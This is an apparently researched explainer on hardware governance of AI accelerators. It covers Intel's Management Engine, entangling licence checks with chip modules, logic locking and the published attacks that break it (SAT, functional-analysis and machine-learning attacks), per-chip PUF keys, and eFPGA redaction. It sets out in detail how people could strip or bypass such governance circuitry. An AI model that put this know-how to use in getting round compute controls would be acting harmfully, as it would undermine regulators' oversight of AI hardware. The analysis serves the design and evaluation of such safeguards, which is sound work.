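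### How PCs came to depend on Intel's Management Engine

Intel's Management Engine, a security block, became necessary for starting the computer. It is a small processor with its own memory and firmware, located in the chipset, the companion chip to a PC's main processor. It also lets companies manage their computers remotely.

Intel introduced the engine in 2006. At first it was nearly a separate block. On systems from 2008–2009 and earlier, owners could disable it and remove its firmware completely, according to Libreboot, a project that makes free start-up firmware for PCs. Version 6.0, which arrived with the first Core i5 and i7 generation in 2009, also handled some hardware start-up and power management. With that version, a PC without valid engine firmware would shut down after 30 minutes.

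Intel's own description of its management engine, *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022), calls the engine's role in starting the platform "essential". The engine configures the chipset's clocks and general-purpose pins, then checks and loads firmware for other units, including the power controller. AMD's equivalent, the security processor, has even more control over start-up. Libreboot reports that AMD's main processor cores stay in reset, unable to run anything, if the security processor's firmware is missing.

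The start-up work and the security functions are still separable. Hasarfaty and Moyal list them as distinct roles in *Behind the Scenes of Intel Security and Manageability Engine*. Star Labs, a company that sells PCs, explains in *The Intel Management Engine* that Intel later added a way to disable everything except the minimum needed to start the processor. Star Labs had found that deleting parts of the firmware could make machines unstable, whereas Intel's own setting was reliable. A governance block with start-up duties would have the same weakness, since engineers could keep the start-up code and leave out the licence check. To resist this, the designer has to make the chip depend on the check itself, which is much harder than adding start-up duties to the block.

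On a finished PC, the engine's first instructions also reject firmware that Intel hasn't signed. The owner can't change those instructions or the fingerprint of Intel's public key stored with them, because both are in permanent memory. An engineer with the chip design can change the fingerprint before a new chip is made, but still needs firmware that can start the hardware.

Writing such firmware from scratch could be slow. Intel supplies a separate package that starts the main processor and its memory, and Libreboot estimates that even the most skilled developer would need years to replace it. But Libreboot notes that fully free code exists for two older Intel generations, so the task is possible. Libreboot's estimate probably doesn't account for current AI tools, and someone with the chip's source code would have much more to work from than Libreboot's developers did.

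### The rewriting ceiling

Engineers can discard a module that has the licence mixed into it and write a new one that does the same ordinary work, however thorough the mixing. Suppose it would take 100 engineer-months to separate the routing switch from its licence counter, but ten to write and test a new switch. The entanglement then adds at most ten engineer-months of work, even if the designer makes it twice as intricate.

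More generally, let *E* be the cheapest way to edit around the entanglement, *wᵢ* the cost of rewriting and testing affected module *i*, and *J* the cost of fitting the new modules into the chip. The cost of removal is then

*R* ≤ min(*E*, Σ*wᵢ* + *J*)

The rewriting cost limits *R*, however high the designer raises *E*. To raise that limit, the designer has to entangle the governance circuits with more modules or with ones that are more expensive to rewrite. If the circuits were entangled with every digital module, removing them could cost as much as rewriting the whole digital design. That should still cost less than inventing a new accelerator, because the engineers could copy a proven architecture and keep using the original software.

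The argument holds only if the engineers know what the module is supposed to do and the files contain everything it needs to do it. If part of the function depends on a secret key that isn't in the files, rewriting the module doesn't recover that part.

The engineers also have to draw the boundary around the new module in the right place. If two neighbouring switches exchange numbers that partly depend on a licence, replacing one leaves the other without data it needs. They then have to replace both, and keep moving the boundary outwards until only ordinary data crosses it. A designer can use this to force a larger rewrite.

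Someone with the source code or a correct netlist doesn't need a written specification for every detail, because the original module's behaviour while its licence signal is held valid shows what the replacement should do.

The ceiling is also falling, because AI agents can now write small chip designs from a description. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that took a 219-word list of requirements and in 12 hours produced the layout of a simple 1.48 GHz processor. By the paper's comparison, the processor performed about as well as a low-end Intel laptop chip from 2011. The follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that this agent reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed very precise specifications. Two months after the first paper, an improved agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models, which it tested and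 mapped to an FPGA.

In November, *ChipOmni* (2026) reported an agent that turned a written description into the finished layout of a small chip with a processor, memory and simple peripherals, totaling 224,181 standard cells. Nobody intervened after the agent started. The standard checks found no violations of the manufacturing rules and no mismatch between the layout and the circuit.

These designs are still tiny. A quarter of one H100 core has roughly 26 million gates, by the estimate used earlier, and ChipOmni's chip has less than 1% as many cells. But a remover only has to write the modules that the designer entangled, not a whole accelerator, and many of those modules could be small. The tools are also becoming ordinary commercial products. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reports that Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all sell AI agents for chip design,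 though the companies' claims about autonomy vary.

### Which modules are expensive to rewrite

Regular arithmetic is probably the easiest part of an accelerator to rewrite, because a matrix unit repeats one small circuit many times and anyone can compute the right answers to test it against. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI system rewrote an 8-by-8 grid of multipliers while keeping its connections and cycle-by-cycle behaviour the same. The new version matched the reference answers and used 77.7% less energy per operation than a plain published design. A rewritten Nvidia unit would be unlikely to improve so much, because experts have already optimised the original. But the task was almost exactly the one a remover faces, which is to replace a module without changing its connections.

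Petrie's example tasks are among the easier ones to reimplement. An adder or a one-bit switch takes minutes to specify and little longer to write, so tying the governance circuits to these tasks adds almost no work beyond finding all the copies.

Memory controllers and the controllers for high-speed links are among the more expensive parts to design. They have to work with real devices whose timing varies with temperature and age, adjust themselves at start-up, and recover from errors that are hard to reproduce in simulation. *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) reports that about half of the AI's tracked outputs needed a correction, and advises other teams to review most deeply the parts closely tied to physical hardware. That project used an FPGA, where fixing a mistake takes an afternoon, whereas a mistake in a new chip could mean paying for another set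 of masks.

The on-chip network also takes more work than its individual switches suggest, because hundreds of correct switches can still deadlock, each waiting for another to free a buffer. Caches raise similar problems, because many cores may read and change the same data at once. The units that schedule instructions are also difficult because the original software may rely on undocumented behaviour. For all of these, writing the code is a small part of the work. According to *AgentDV* (2026), generating a test environment for a complete module is still a challenge for AI, especially modelling the expected behaviour and covering the ways the module communicates. The remover can take the expected behaviour from the original design, but still has to choose enough situations to test.

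A designer who wants the licensing circuitry to be hard to remove would merge it with the memory controllers, the network's flow control and the instruction scheduler, and leave the multipliers alone. But the electrical part of a memory or link interface is usually hard IP, meaning its layout is fixed for one manufacturing process. If the buyer has to use a different fab, the engineers must replace that circuit anyway, so tying the licensing circuitry to it adds little work.

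### What compliant designers pay

The modules that take a remover the most work to rewrite are also the riskiest for an honest designer to complicate, partly because added logic can slow the chip. Every signal has to arrive within one tick of the clock, so the slowest path limits the speed of all the circuits that share that clock. If that path takes 600 picoseconds and a licence gate adds ten, those circuits run nearly 2% slower. Petrie would put the blocks where signals have time to spare. That works for a gating or working block, which can go almost anywhere, but signals in flow control and scheduling often have none. Ma and colleagues decided against throttling the GPU's compute pipeline because the changes would be costly and affect other kinds of work more.

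Verification is harder for an honest designer than for the remover. The designer has to show that the chip works with a licence, stops without one and recovers when a new one arrives. The licence could expire at any moment, including while a packet is crossing the switch or a core is mid-calculation, and each additional module tied to the governance circuits adds more of these cases to test. The remover can ignore them all because the altered chip never loses permission.

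Bugs in the block can also disable a chip that its owner is entitled to use. If 10,000 blocks must all work and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing over the chip's life, the blocks will disable about 1% of chips. If each block's chance of failing is one in 100,000, they will disable nearly 10%. Manufacturers could reduce the losses by switching off a faulty core along with its blocks, as they already do for ordinary defects. A logical mistake in the shared design would be worse because it would affect every chip. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use, but argues that the usual methods for testing licensed components can manage the risk.

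Honest users would depend on the regulator to keep issuing licences. Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day, so the regulator would have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 per second. If an attack or a political dispute interrupted the service for longer than the licences last, a million chips would stop. Petrie proposes licences that last several days, alternative ways to deliver them and backup copies of the signing keys.

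Buyers would also have to trust a chip that is designed to be able to stop working. Petrie notes that each licence request sends about ten kilobytes of random-looking data out of the chip, which could worry the operator of an isolated data centre because stolen information could look the same. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets one party disable their chips remotely. An open design would help reassure them, but a hidden dependency works only while its existence is secret. Inspectors who found undocumented links between a licence block and the memory controller would have good reason to treat them as a backdoor.

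Every compliant company would pay these costs for every chip generation, even if no one stole a design. Gating blocks already make finished chips harder to misuse, and they cost comparatively little. Merged control is worth its extra cost only if the attacker is likely to have a netlist or layout but not the readable source, because someone with the source can change the licence key and leave the rest of the entanglement in place.

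## Locking the design with a secret key

Engineers can rewrite an entangled module only if the design files contain everything it needs, and logic locking keeps a secret key out of those files. The designer alters a circuit so that it computes correctly only with the key, and loads the key into each chip after manufacture. A thief who copies the fab's files can still delete the governance block and have the chip made elsewhere, but the new chips won't compute correctly without the key.

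Researchers developed logic locking against piracy, mainly to stop a contract fab from making and selling extra chips. The published locks have a poor record. Most of the attacks that broke them need only the design files and one working chip, and some need only the files.

### A selector with two key bits

A selector has two data inputs, *a* and *b*, and a control input, *s*. It outputs *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0. One way to build it is to compute *s* AND *a*, compute (NOT *s*) AND *b*, and combine the two results with an OR gate. *Implementing Homomorphic Encryption-Based Logic Locking in System-on-Chip Designs* (2026) illustrates locking with a selector whose key is 0, 1.

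To lock the circuit, the designer puts an XOR gate after the first AND gate and an XNOR gate after the second, and connects one key bit to each. The XOR gate passes its signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and inverts it if the bit is 1. The XNOR gate does the opposite. The right key is therefore 0 for the XOR gate and 1 for the XNOR gate.

| Inputs | Number of cases | Output with key 0, 1 (right) | Key 1, 1 | Key 0, 0 | Key 1, 0 |
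|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selected input is 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *s* = 1 and *a* = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *s* = 0 and *b* = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every wrong key gives the wrong output in at least half of the eight cases. The fab receives the selector with its two extra gates but not the key. When the chips come back, the designer writes the key into tamper-resistant memory on each one.

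A licence check is easy to satisfy because it signals approval with a single bit set to 1. A lock with *k* key bits needs one particular value out of 2ᵏ, and that value isn't in the design files. With 128 key bits, there are too many possible values to try them all.

But anyone who can see the gates in this small lock can read its key, because an XOR gate means a key bit of 0 and an XNOR gate means a key bit of 1. Designers try to hide this link by running the locked circuit through synthesis again. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that this often fails because synthesis software makes predictable, local changes that depend on the key bits, so a machine-learning program can learn to read the bits from the surrounding gates.

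### The attack of 2015

The first well-known scheme, EPIC (2008), put key gates at random places in a circuit. Its defenders relied on the number of combinations an attacker would have to try. *Threats on Logic Locking* (Azar, Kamali and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a small circuit with 20 inputs and 80 key gates, for which an exhaustive search would take up to 2¹⁰⁰ tests.

Attackers soon found that they could work out the key one bit at a time, by choosing inputs that carried a single key bit through to an output and comparing the result with a working chip. The effort then grew in proportion to the number of key bits instead of doubling with each one. Designers responded by placing the key gates where they would interfere with one another.

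In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik published an attack that defeated every locking scheme then known. It uses a satisfiability (SAT) solver, software that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions. The solver finds an input for which two possible keys give different outputs. The attacker runs that input on a working chip to get the right output, then rules out every key that gives a different one. This repeats until all the remaining keys give the same output for every input, so any of them will unlock the design.

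One query is enough to find the selector's key. If all three inputs are 0, a working chip outputs 0, while any of the three wrong keys gives 1. A larger circuit needs more queries, but if each answer ruled out half of the remaining keys, 128 answers would find a 128-bit key. *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) adds that the attack eliminates whole classes of keys, each made up of keys that make the circuit behave the same way. A long key therefore gives little protection if there are few classes or if each answer eliminates many of them.

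### Locks that give up one key at a time

In the years after the attack, designers tried to make each answer reveal almost nothing about the key. In two of their schemes, SARLock and Anti-SAT, a wrong key corrupts the output for only one or a few inputs. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) explains that such schemes force the attacker to eliminate wrong keys one by one. A 64-bit key could then take about 2⁶⁴ queries.

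A chip that almost always gives the right answer with the wrong key is hardly locked. Azar and colleagues describe how attackers exploited this. In one case, they accepted a wrong key, found the few inputs that gave wrong outputs, and added a small circuit to correct those outputs. In another, they stopped the key search early, once the remaining error rate was low enough.

Attackers could also remove the lock. SARLock's locking circuit was separate from the original logic and its output was nearly always 0, so an attacker could identify that signal and hold it at 0 permanently. Anti-SAT was harder to spot, but attackers could still find it from the lopsided signals inside it. Stripping a licence check works the same way, except that the attacker holds its output at 1.

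The next idea, stripped-functionality locking, was to change the original circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for certain chosen inputs, then add a restoring circuit that corrects them if it has the right key. Anyone who deletes the restoring circuit is left with a circuit that gives wrong outputs. A group at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus put such a lock on a physical chip. The chip contained an ARM microprocessor with some of its controllers locked, and GlobalFoundries made it in Singapore on a 65-nanometre process. NYU Abu Dhabi's *First Chip Resilient to Hardware-Level Threats* (2017) reports that the chip hangs without the key. It published everything about the chip except the key and invited people to attack it.

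A year later, *Functional Analysis Attacks on Logic Locking* (Sirone and Subramanyan, 2018) showed that this kind of lock can leave its key in the design files. In a small four-input example, the designer makes the output wrong only when the inputs are 1001. The restoring circuit flips the output when the inputs match the key, so the right key is also 1001. But the damaged circuit needs a gate that recognises 1001 to produce the error, and an attacker who finds that gate can read the key from it.

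In a real netlist, synthesis will have merged that gate into thousands of others. Sirone and Subramanyan looked for gates with the mathematical properties that a recognising gate must have. Their attack defeated 65 of 80 locked test circuits. For 58 of the 65, it produced exactly one candidate key, so the attacker did not need a working chip. Where several candidates remained, an attacker with a working chip could identify the right key much faster than with the 2015 attack. The result covers TTLock and only one variant of stripped-functionality locking.

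### The record up to 2026

*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) lists ten schemes proposed after the 2015 attack. Researchers had already published attacks on five of them, including SRCLock, which was designed specifically to resist SAT solvers. *Resolving the Trilemma in Logic Encryption* (Zhou, Rezaei and Shen, 2019) describes a general conflict among three things designers want from a lock: resistance to key search, a hidden structure and low overhead.

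Karn and colleagues report that attacks that don't require a working chip now dominate recent research, and many use machine learning. A program called MuxLink predicts which of two wires a locked selector should connect, and reached up to 100% accuracy on some leading locking schemes. Another, GNN-RE, can recognise what part of a circuit does while the lock is still in place. This weakens a governance lock, because an attacker who recognises a locked module may be able to write a replacement without finding the key.

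Karn and colleagues instead propose encrypting the logic itself. They write a circuit as a string of bits, with 0 for one type of gate and 1 for another, encrypt the string with the AES cipher, and turn the result back into gates. They then add a second circuit to correct the scrambled circuit's outputs. The method did better than earlier schemes in their tests, which covered only attacks made without a working chip.

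The locking scheme from Karn and colleagues should do badly against someone who has a working chip. In their equations, the scrambled circuit's contribution cancels out, and the key bits only decide whether each output is inverted. With a wrong key, each output is therefore either always right or always inverted. One query to a working chip would show which outputs to flip, however strong the cipher used to scramble the gates.

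The newest approach changes the lock with each clock tick, so an attacker can't treat the circuit as a fixed function. An earlier version, STREAMLOCK, masks a circuit's outputs with a stream of bits that a cipher generates from a 128-bit key. Tambe, Lodge and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* that an attacker with the netlist can ignore the cipher and take the correct signal from the wire just before the mask.

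The team therefore spread the masks through the inside of the circuit. An attacker who didn't know where the masks were would have to search more than 10⁴⁵ possible sets of locations in the largest of three test circuits, but only six in the smallest circuit's worst-protected case. The team concedes that an attacker who knows the locations can in principle undo the masks one by one, because the original logic is still in the files.

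Nearly all of these tests used small public benchmark circuits, and nobody has published an attack on a locked commercial accelerator. An accelerator's size protects it less than one might expect, because an attacker only has to analyse the locked modules. Sirone and Subramanyan point out that key inputs are easy to tell from ordinary ones because they connect to the memory that holds the key. An attacker can therefore use the key inputs to find the locked modules.

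### How much damage a wrong key can do

A useful lock must resist key search and make the chip useless to anyone with the wrong key. *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, 2021) shows how these aims conflict in one form of stripped-functionality locking.

If the designer protects *c* input patterns, each *k* bits long, a wrong key gives wrong outputs for a fraction *e* = *c*/2ᵏ of all inputs. If *c* is a power of two, the 2015 attack finds the key within *q* queries with probability *q* × *e*, so it needs at most about 1/*e* queries.

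With 32-bit patterns and only one of them protected, a wrong key produces a wrong output for one input in 4.3 billion, and the attack could take 4.3 billion queries. To make a wrong key do so for about one input in a thousand, the designer must protect about four million patterns. The attack then needs only about a thousand queries, which Liu and colleagues say takes minutes.

They also prove more generally that the expected number of queries is at least 1/γ, where γ is the average share of inputs that a wrong key spoils (two-thirds for the selector). Because this is a lower limit, it guarantees a long search when wrong keys spoil few inputs, but a lock whose wrong keys spoil many may still take many queries to break. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2018), in *On The Approximation Resiliency Of Logic Locking And Ic Camouflaging Schemes*, proposed locks that they said combine high damage with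 a high number of queries. The limit also assumes that the attacker picks inputs more or less at random. For the selector it is 1.5 queries, but an attacker who chooses the input well needs only one.

### Locked AI accelerators

The conflict is worse for AI arithmetic because neural networks tolerate some errors. Liu and colleagues simulated a processor with a locked multiplier and ran five image-recognition tasks on it with nearly correct keys. For the most error-tolerant tasks, accuracy fell noticeably only if the lock could be broken within about 1,000 queries. A lock strong enough to resist the 2015 attack did not noticeably reduce accuracy on these tasks.

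Two other studies support the same conclusion. *On the Limitations of Logic Locking the Approximate Circuits* (2022) considered an attacker who has some of the key bits, and found that a wrongly unlocked circuit can still run a neural network with acceptable results. Xu (2023), in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, looked for wrong keys that would make a locked accelerator misclassify one chosen type of input. In the largest accelerator tested, one such key cut accuracy on the chosen inputs by 74% but on other inputs by only 1.7% on average. Someone who wants a stripped chip could instead look for a wrong key that barely reduces accuracy on any type of input.

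Large language models tolerate some kinds of damage much better than others. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that removing a quarter of the layers from Llama2-13B, a Meta model, reduced its performance only slightly. It also cites a study of a smaller Llama model in which suppressing six unusually large values did more harm than removing hundreds of thousands of ordinary weights. A lock might therefore do little if it spoils random calculations, but could cripple the model if it targets the largest values.

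Liu and colleagues tried a similar approach, with a lock that concentrates its errors on a few critical inputs. They chose these inputs by corrupting every calculation that used a particular value, one value at a time, and measuring how much accuracy an AI model lost. Every wrong key causes errors on at least one critical input, yet the expected number of queries is (2ⁿ + *m*)/2, where *n* is the number of input bits used for the lock and *m* is the number of critical inputs. For 32 bits and four critical inputs, that is over two billion queries.

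This formula again assumes that the solver picks inputs at random. Every wrong key spoils at least one critical input, so an attacker who tries those inputs first can rule out all the wrong keys in *m* queries, here four. Liu and colleagues reply that an attacker can't easily observe which values reach the locked module. That defence seems weak for AI, because anyone can download an open model and repeat the measurement used to find the critical inputs.

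Li and colleagues built the closest thing to a lock for a modern accelerator, but it protects language models rather than the chip design. They shuffle some of a model's internal values, and a small module at the output of the chip's multiplier array uses a key to put them back in order. With 7,168 key bits, this adds less than 0.1% to the computation. The locked model works only on a chip with the right key, but ordinary models don't need the module, so a buyer with their own models could leave it out of the altered design. This kind of lock might keep a company's models from running on chips stripped of governance circuitry, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making those chips.

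Locking an accelerator's multipliers has a more basic flaw. Engineers already know what a multiplier does, so they can discard the locked one and write another without the key or a working chip.

Control logic is a better place for a lock, because its behaviour is less public and a single error can stop the chip. If a wrong key spoils one controller input in 4.3 billion, and all inputs are equally common, a controller running at 1.5 billion clock cycles per second will make an error about every three seconds. A key search could still take 4.3 billion queries, or 50 days at a thousand per second. Real controllers receive some inputs constantly and others never, so the designer would have to choose the spoiled inputs carefully. Even then, an attack like Sirone and Subramanyan's, which extracts the key from the circuit's structure, avoids nearly all of the queries.

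### What researchers have proved

Repeated failures led some researchers to ask what a lock could achieve in principle. Beerel and colleagues define security as a game. An attacker chooses two circuits of the same size. The designer tosses a coin to pick one, locks it and gives it to the attacker without the key, and the attacker guesses which circuit it is. The lock is secure if no attacker with a given amount of computing time can guess correctly with probability above ½ + δ, where δ is very small.

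A universal circuit meets this definition. It takes two inputs, a description of any circuit *C* with up to *n* gates and an ordinary input *x*, and outputs whatever *C* would output for *x*:

U(*C*, *x*) = *C*(*x*)

The fab makes U, and the description of *C* is the key. The fab would receive the same files for every circuit of the same size, so the files reveal only the size of *C*. Even an attacker with unlimited computing time can only guess, so δ is zero.

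A universal circuit is much larger than the circuit it replaces. For a circuit of *n* gates, it needs on the order of *n* log *n* gates and a key with a similar number of bits. With about a million gates (2²⁰), log₂ *n* is 20, so the key would be roughly 21 million bits and the circuit would be at least twenty times larger, before counting a constant factor that the formula leaves out. On the same basis, a quarter of one H100 core, earlier estimated at 26 million gates, would grow to more than 600 million. In *Logic Locking*, Masserova, Garg and colleagues examined universal circuits in hardware and found that they took significantly more area and power and ran significantly slower, so they turned to reconfigurable logic to get the same effect with less overhead. A universal circuit could be practical for a small controller, but not for most of an accelerator.

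Beerel and colleagues also prove that any lock that meets their definition with a key even slightly shorter than *n* log *n* bits can be used to construct a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers routinely rely on such functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. A 128-bit key for a million-gate circuit would be far below this limit, so the lock's security would have to depend on a cryptographic assumption of this kind. The theorem doesn't show that such a lock exists. Beerel and colleagues knew of no existing scheme that used such an assumption, which suggests that none meets their definition.

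The definition guarantees that even someone with a working chip can learn nothing more from the locked circuit's files than they could by querying the chip and knowing the circuit's size. It doesn't limit what they can learn from the chip's answers, which for some circuits reveal nearly everything.

Shamsi, Pan and Jin (2019) address this second problem in *On the Impossibility of Approximation-Resilient Circuit Locking*. Their attacker has the locked circuit, makes up to *q* queries to a working chip, and must then produce an approximate copy that gives the wrong output for at most a fraction ε of all inputs. With an ideal lock, the attacker's advantage over someone who makes the same queries and guesses the remaining outputs would shrink exponentially. They prove that for large classes of circuits, no lock can achieve this. The proof uses established results from learning theory about which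 functions a program can learn from examples.

Some locks could still work, because the result covers only some circuits and concerns approximate copies. Shamsi and colleagues also prove that a lock can prevent exact recovery with polynomial overhead, meaning the locked circuit's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the original's. For approximate copies, they prove a weaker guarantee that the attacker does no better than the best possible learner given only a working chip and limits on the circuit's size and depth. Beerel and colleagues found that this guarantee was impossible to satisfy as formally worded, and they proposed a corrected version.

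For most products, an approximate copy is useless, because a processor that occasionally adds wrongly will crash. A buyer who trains neural networks may accept an approximate copy of the arithmetic circuits, so the impossibility result matters more for accelerators than for most chips. It matters less for the controllers, which have to be copied almost exactly.

### Which copies of the design are locked

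Designers usually lock the netlist, after engineers have written and tested the source code (RTL) without the lock. The company's servers therefore hold an unlocked version of the design, and a thief who takes it doesn't need the key. Locking does nothing against theft of the RTL, which is the most valuable kind of leak. It protects only later copies, such as the netlist at a contractor or the layout at the fab.

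The company could write the lock into the RTL as well, but its engineers have to simulate a working chip, so they would need either the key or a simulation that contains it. The test suite is also a risk, because it pairs inputs with correct outputs and can partly replace a working chip.

Locking is more useful when the design goes to a lawful licensee. The licensor could supply only a locked netlist, have a participating fab make the chips, and load the key itself before delivery. If the licensee's government later left the agreement, the licensee couldn't make the design elsewhere without breaking the lock, though it would have a large stock of working chips to study. The licensor would lose some business, since many licensees want readable source code so that they can adapt the design.

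The protection depends partly on who keeps the key. If the designer keeps it, an employee who can copy the netlist may be able to copy the key too. To keep the key out of the company, a regulator could generate it, lock the netlist and load the key into every chip at its own facility. But each company's production would then have to pass through the regulator, and the company would still have the unlocked RTL.

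Locking also doesn't limit how a chip's owner uses it. Once the designer has loaded the key, the chip runs anything. Controlling use would require the chip to erase the key at intervals and receive it again with each licence, encrypted so that only that chip could read it. This would fix the main weakness of a yes-or-no check, since an engineer couldn't replace the licence with a constant 1. But any chip with a valid licence holds the decrypted key while it runs.

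### Working chips as references

Finished accelerators are easy to obtain, and the buyer of a stripped design needs very few, perhaps only one, which they might rent. Li and colleagues assume their attacker can query a working system through a cloud service. This rules out governance locks designed only to stop attackers who don't have a working chip.

Querying a locked module deep inside a chip is harder than querying the chip as a whole. Most published attacks are designed for an attacker who can set and read every register. The chains of flip-flops that factories use for testing give this access, but manufacturers can disable them before sale. Software can still feed any numbers to a multiplier, but it has only indirect control over a memory controller or scheduler. This limited access is another reason to lock the control logic, and it may be the strongest practical obstacle for an attacker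 who relies on queries.

An attacker with a good laboratory could skip the queries and try to read the key out of a chip. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar argued in 2019 that probing a working chip's registers would reveal the key, and that this undermines logic locking as a whole. Beerel and colleagues reply that protection against probing is a separate problem that designers can address separately. That is reasonable for a theory of locking, but a governance scheme needs both the locking and the protection against probing to work.

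Tamper resistance also protects less here than against people who alter finished chips. Someone who strips a design has to extract the key from only one chip, and can then write it into the altered design as a constant so that every chip made from the new masks works. Destroying dozens of accelerators in failed attempts would add little to the cost of a large production run.

### A different key for every chip

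If every chip had a different key, a key taken from one chip would be useless in the others. Designers usually do this with a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that turns small manufacturing differences between chips into a different string of bits for each chip. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026) surveys designs that derive a lock's key from a PUF.

However, every chip made from the same masks has the same logic, so the same key unlocks them all. Suppose the key is 1011. One chip's PUF produces 0110, so the designer stores 1101 on that chip, and XOR gates combine the two strings to give 1011. Another chip's PUF produces 1100, so the designer stores 0111, which also gives 1011. Neither stored code works on the other chip, but the locked logic receives the same key on both.

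This stops a fab from making extra copies of the original chip and activating them with a code taken from a legitimate chip. But someone who has the inner key, 1011, and can edit the design can delete the PUF and connect the key directly to the locked logic. Karimian similarly warns that a correctly locked circuit may still run if someone exposes, reconstructs or bypasses its key.

Chips would need different logic to require different inner keys. The designer could order separate masks for each variant, which would be far too expensive for more than a few variants, or leave part of the logic for someone to set after manufacture. Changing the key with each generation of accelerators is much easier. The buyer would then have to break the lock again every year or two, but each success would still unlock as many chips as their fab could make.

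## Keeping essential parts out of the design files

A locked design still contains the original circuit in some form, and many attacks on locks exploit this. A company can instead leave an essential circuit out of the files, so that anyone who steals or licenses them gets an incomplete design. It could put a blank programmable region where the circuit should be, have two fabs make different layers of the chip, or move a function to a second chip. These methods help only if whoever has the files can't obtain the missing part or easily make a substitute.

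### A blank region in the chip

FPGAs, the chips that customers can rewire, also come as blocks that a designer can place inside an ordinary chip. Such an embedded FPGA consists mainly of small lookup tables and the switches that connect them. A table with three inputs stores eight bits, one for each combination of inputs. The selector used earlier to illustrate locking outputs *a* when *s* is 1 and *b* when *s* is 0. With the inputs *s*, *a*, *b* listed in order from 000 to 111, its table holds 01010011. If the table holds 01101001 instead, the same hardware outputs the last binary digit of *s* + *a* + *b*. Eight bits allow 256 functions, and the fab receives the same layout for all of them.

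Researchers call this method redaction. The designer replaces a module with an embedded FPGA and sends the design to the fab. When the chips come back, the designer loads a bitstream, the file that fills the FPGA's lookup tables and sets its switches. This approach is similar to using a universal circuit and has less overhead, but it lacks the universal circuit's proof of security.

Suitable embedded FPGAs already exist. In *NSA Evaluation of Commercially Available Embedded FPGAs*, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2023) examined four suppliers that had together supported more than 100 chip projects. The agency judged their products ready for defence chips and a good way to hide sensitive circuits from a manufacturer. But none of the suppliers built in encryption or authentication for the bitstream, so the chip's designer has to add them.

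### Area and speed

In *Exploring eFPGA-based Redaction for IP Protection* (2021), Bhandari, Moosa and colleagues added embedded FPGAs of several sizes to PicoSoC, a small open-source chip design with one processor. Each FPGA was a square grid of tiles with eight lookup tables per tile. The team also tried to recover the bitstreams of three grid sizes with a SAT solver.

| Grid | Added area | Added power | Added delay | Attempt to recover the bitstream |
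|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7% | 34% | 46% | Succeeded in about 9 minutes |
| 4 × 4 | 27% | 64% | 76% | Unfinished after 48 hours |
| 5 × 5 | 60% | 88% | 201% | Unfinished after 48 hours |
| 6 × 6 | 140% | 129% | 267% | Not attempted |

With the largest grid, PicoSoC could run at only about a quarter of its original speed. The hidden logic also takes far more space than ordinary gates. The 4 × 4 grid was 82 times the size of the module it replaced, and in the two worst cases among the other designs tested, the grid was over 6,000 times the size. The number of connections often determined the size of the grid, rather than the amount of logic. A 12-bit adder, for example, needed a 7 × 7 grid but used only 19% of the grid's logic.

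Later work avoids some of this waste. *ARIANNA* (2025) describes software that tailors the embedded FPGA to the modules it will hide. *NuRedact* (Das, Azar and Kamali, 2026) removes the unused tiles. In one processor module that used only five of 36 tiles, this cut the area by 83% at the default settings, and the best result was a ninefold reduction. Modules that already filled a single tile shrank by only 10%.

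The extra area hardly matters for an accelerator. The 6 × 6 grid added 0.15 square millimetres to PicoSoC on an old 45-nanometre process, while an H100 covers about 814. A copy in each of the H100 design's 144 cores would take up less than 3% of the chip, and less still on a modern process. The delay is a bigger problem because it limits which circuits a designer can hide without slowing the chip.

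In *REDACTOR*, Baddour, Hedayatipour and Rezaei (2025) hid parts of the controllers in a small neural-network accelerator. The controller that loads the model's weights grew by 30–33% and became 25–27% slower. The controller that manages the main calculation grew by about 150% and became 23% slower. These figures are for the controllers alone, so the whole accelerator would grow much less, but it would still run slower if one of these controllers was on its slowest path.

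### Recovering the missing function

The SAT attack treats the bitstream as a very long key. It works less well on embedded FPGAs because their switches can connect the logic in loops, which interfere with the solver. Attackers get around this by giving the solver many linked copies of the circuit with the loops cut. Bhandari and colleagues needed 190 copies for the 3 × 3 grid. The 5 × 5 grid required 1,441 copies and a computer with 512 gigabytes of memory.

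Results vary a lot between studies. Baddour and colleagues recovered the bitstreams of seven of their eight embedded FPGAs, each in under two minutes, but could not recover the eighth within a six-hour limit. Das and colleagues recovered two of ten, one in a little over two hours and the other in a little over eleven. The length of a bitstream was a poor guide to how hard it was to recover, since an 861-bit bitstream was not recovered but a 937-bit one was. Das and colleagues used a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, so their eight failures are weak evidence of what a state with a data centre could recover.

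An attacker can also observe what the hidden region does and ignore its tables and switches. *FuncTeller* (Han, Shayan and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that, in practical circuits, the inputs that produce a 1 tend to resemble one another. When the program finds one such input, it tries similar ones and gradually builds an approximate copy of the circuit. The copies averaged over 85% accuracy. For a processor with 18,000 gates, accuracy was 81% with a half-hour time limit and 88.5% with a ten-hour limit. For the AES cipher it was 50%, no better than guessing.

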